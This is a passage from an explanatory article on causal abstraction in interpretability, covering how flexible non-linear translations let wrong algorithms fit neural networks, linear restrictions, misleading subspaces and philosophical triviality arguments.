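For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof also requires edited hidden states to remain distinct in later layers, which is a stronger condition than keeping ordinary inputs distinct.

### Perfect scores from networks that cannot do the task

Proving that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of translation: a selection of neurons, an orthogonal matrix, and a reversible residual network (RevNet), in which each layer has an exact inverse. They measured IIA on examples held out from training.

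The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task and networks of three 16-neuron layers that solved it with over 99% accuracy. With orthogonal matrices, the scores for the algorithms that compare pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as in Geiger and colleagues' original experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. So the earlier finding that the comparisons are present in one layer and gone from a later one holds only for linear translations. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex translations scored over 80%.

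An algorithm that stores the first object and leaves everything else to the last step scored only about 50% with every kind of translation. The RevNet couldn't exceed 55% even on its training data when that contained 1.28 million interventions. It reached over 99% when the training data contained only 1,000, few enough for it to memorise.

The other main task was indirect object identification. Given "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", a language model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. With a RevNet, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. After training, the fit was somewhat worse for the two smallest models.

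The largest model starts to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The following table shows when each translation gave a nearly perfect score for it:

| Translation | Nearly perfect IIA |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal matrix | only towards the end of training |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | later in training |
| RevNet with 4 layers | almost throughout, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 8 layers | throughout, including before training |

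These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also can't be exact abstractions, because when the base and the source are the same input, copying a coordinate changes nothing and the untrained network gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. Two randomly chosen inputs are rarely the same, so these errors barely affect the score. Adding pairs of identical inputs to the test would expose the problem.

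The training curves suggest that the translation itself learned the task. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed level between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. The language model's weights were frozen, so only the translation could have changed.

When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, trained from different random seeds, they couldn't find a translation that worked for one of them, even among the complex ones, although that version had learned the task. They suspect that they hadn't tuned the training well enough.

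In a further experiment, the researchers knew the right algorithm because they had trained it into the network. The input is six vectors. Let c₁ be whether the first two are equal, c₂ whether the middle two are, and c₃ whether the last two are. The answer is "(c₁ and c₂) or (c₂ and c₃)". One algorithm computes the two "and"s first. The other computes c₂ and "c₁ or c₃", and then combines them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's. The scores in that layer were:

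| Algorithm built into the network | Its IIA, linear | Other algorithm's IIA, linear | IIA of both, RevNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two "and"s first | about 1 | about 0.75 | about 1 |
| "Or" first | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 1 |

The score identified the algorithm that the researchers had built in when the translation was linear, but not when it was a RevNet. This is stronger evidence against free translations than the result from untrained networks, because these networks solve the task and the wrong algorithm still passes.

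### Restricting the translation

One response is to allow only linear translations. This restriction rules out algorithm B, and it identified the right algorithm in both trained networks. For the largest Pythia model, the linear scores also rose along with the model's accuracy. But the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and how they encode it is part of what researchers want to find out. A linear translation may therefore miss real structure, while an unrestricted one can find structure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

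Some networks violate the linear assumption. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found what they call "onion" representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes these as vectors whose direction encodes the symbol and whose order of magnitude encodes the position. Suppose the first symbol has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then has 1.01 along the direction for A and 0.1 along the direction for B. Changing the third symbol to B gives 1 and 0.11. The first and third symbols share a direction, so no rotation can separate them. To read the third symbol, we have to look at a single decimal digit, as in the earlier integer example.

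It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that they knew of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers have found curved patterns in such models, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate.

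We could instead allow non-linear translations and limit their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) used description length. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate never produced an accepted answer.

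These ideas would still help with the Pythia results. The eight-layer RevNet scores just as well on Pythia before training as after it, so its score doesn't measure what the model has learned, whereas the linear score does. The ideas help less with the two algorithms for "and". Algorithm B's translation needs only one condition, whether x₁ is above 0.5. Reading a digit out of an onion representation takes at least as much work, so a limit loose enough to allow the onions would probably also allow algorithm B.

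Another option is to limit how much a translation can magnify differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations through linear maps that cannot make any vector longer. Such a limit would help against answer keys, which rely on telling apart hidden states that are only 0.0006 apart. However, the paper uses the limit to compare networks, not to test alignments. Algorithm B also doesn't need magnification to fit, since its translation only rearranges the corners of a square.

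### Does everything implement every computation?

Philosophers discussed this problem long before neural networks became the main example. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that almost any physical system implements any computation if the definition of "implements" is loose enough. Suppose a rock passes through three physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃, while a simple machine goes through A, B and A. If we label r₁ and r₃ as A and r₂ as B, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine.

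Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than matching one sequence. The computation's states must have components, each realised in the physical system, and the causal relations among the physical parts must mirror those among the components. The rock doesn't implement the computation because nothing in it corresponds to what the machine would have done from a different state. Causal abstraction has similar requirements, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even these are not enough if we can choose the translation freely. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument.

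They give an example of their own, a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is equal, and D₂ holds the final answer, which the output copies. The second pair is equal exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree, so we can translate (D₁, D₂) into the two comparisons, and the usual two-step algorithm is then an exact abstraction of the circuit. But to set "the first pair is equal" to false and keep the second comparison, we have to set D₁ to false and also rewire D₂ so that it is true exactly when the second pair is unequal.

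Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that this circuit implements the two-step algorithm. An experimenter can use the translation to control the circuit in the algorithm's terms, and they think implementation requires nothing more. But they deny that every implementation makes a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, rather than to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs.

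The paper gives the example of a child who can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to manage when arrows replace the faces. We have no reason to expect such generalization from an algorithm that needs a contrived translation. Linear translations have had some success in predicting behavior on new cases. According to the paper, Huang and colleagues (2025) used variables located with linear translations to predict how models behave on variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

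Free translations also make it harder to say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and therefore gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with this exception built in describes the network exactly, so under that description the network represents nothing incorrectly. We can say that it mistook the pair for an equal one only if we prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, which fits slightly less well.

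The paper also presents the difficulty of finding the translations as reassuring, saying that even reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn them. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but for most of the other algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried, the RevNets did learn translations, often nearly perfect ones.

The experiments give more support to the demand for generalisation. The main Pythia experiments tested on new sentences but reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer found an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear translation scored reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which the ordinary test set had not done.

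However, generalisation doesn't always distinguish one algorithm from another. In the experiment with the built-in algorithms, the wrong algorithm passed even though the test vectors were new. No further input can count against algorithm B either, because there are only four inputs and P is correct on all of them. Requiring success on new inputs works against translations that memorise answers, but less well against those that use a simple rule to recode information the network really has.

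### Misleading linear subspaces

Even if translations must be linear, the problem that Makelov and colleagues raised in 2023 remains. A subspace can combine a direction that later layers ignore with one that affects the output but is normally constant.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention isn't faulty just because it uses directions that later layers ignore, and that some of the apparent illusions may come from how the experiments were evaluated. A small example supports the first point. Suppose two neurons u and w both store x, and later layers use only w. Copying the component along (1, 1)/√2 from a source with (u, w) = (2, 2) into a base with (0, 0) gives (2, 2), which is the right hidden state. Including the ignored neuron u causes no error here because w varies with x, whereas in Makelov and colleagues' case w would be constant. To tell which case applies to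 a given network, an experimenter has to check separately how each direction behaves on ordinary inputs.

That check may not be enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe subspaces that combine two unrelated directions, both of which vary on ordinary inputs. In their thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no effect on anything. A suitable linear translation can then make gender appear to control the verb.

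Let g be the added neuron, with −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Let n be the direction for number, with −1 for singular subjects, and suppose the model writes "are" whenever n is positive. Both words are singular, so in coordinates (g, n) the hidden state is (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman". Copying the component along (1, 1)/√2 from "woman" into "man" adds 2 to each coordinate, which gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are". Copying it from "man" into "woman" gives (0, −3), and the model writes "is". In both cases n changes because the words differ in gender, although the model never connects gender and number.

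The error in this example is easy to catch with two sentences that are both about a woman. Copying then changes nothing, so the model still writes "is", although the supposed rule predicts "are". An experiment that only uses pairs with different genders would not reveal the error, just as random pairs did not reveal the failures of the untrained networks.

The paper reports that distributed alignment search finds such features in real models, on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, when it uses linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. The paper concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful, even when the translation is linear.

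### Several explanations for one network

Using a different method, Méloux and colleagues (2025) reached a related result: several algorithms can fit the same network, and one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it. This is not always a problem. In the equality networks, the algorithm with both comparisons and the algorithm with only the first comparison both scored almost perfectly, but the second just leaves out a variable. By contrast, Algorithms A and B divide the same computation in incompatible ways, so someone who wanted to edit "the first input" would have to edit the network differently depending on which algorithm they used.

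*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that exactness shows only that two models agree under corresponding interventions, not where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. One variable can have several possible locations, and anyone who wants to monitor or remove it needs to know where it is represented, because a monitor on one copy can miss a change to another.

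Jørgensen's forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes an ambiguity that arises even without an unusual translation. In a simple version, a network has two inputs that are always equal, so only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The network copies X₁ into a hidden variable H, copies H to the output, and ignores X₂. In the high-level model, X₂ determines H, and H determines the output. The two models agree on both pairs, and they agree whenever we fix H. The high-level model therefore passes as an abstraction, although it has the wrong input as the cause. If (0, 1) could occur, the high-level model would predict 1 and the network would output 0.

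One commenter suggested attaching the condition "X₁ = X₂" to the explanation, since explanations that hold only for typical inputs can still be useful. Jørgensen answered that the condition would make the predictions correct, but the explanation still wouldn't be a good one, because the high-level model would misdescribe how the network works on those inputs. Another commenter pointed out that any abstraction tested on a finite set of inputs could fail on the next input. Jørgensen agreed, but said his main point was about the mechanism, not generalisation.

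The puzzle arises only if we forbid inputs where X₁ and X₂ differ. If we allow a hard intervention on X₂ alone, it changes the high-level model's output but not the network's, so the abstraction fails. We can usually intervene this way on a neural network, since we can run it on (0, 1) even if the data contains no such example.
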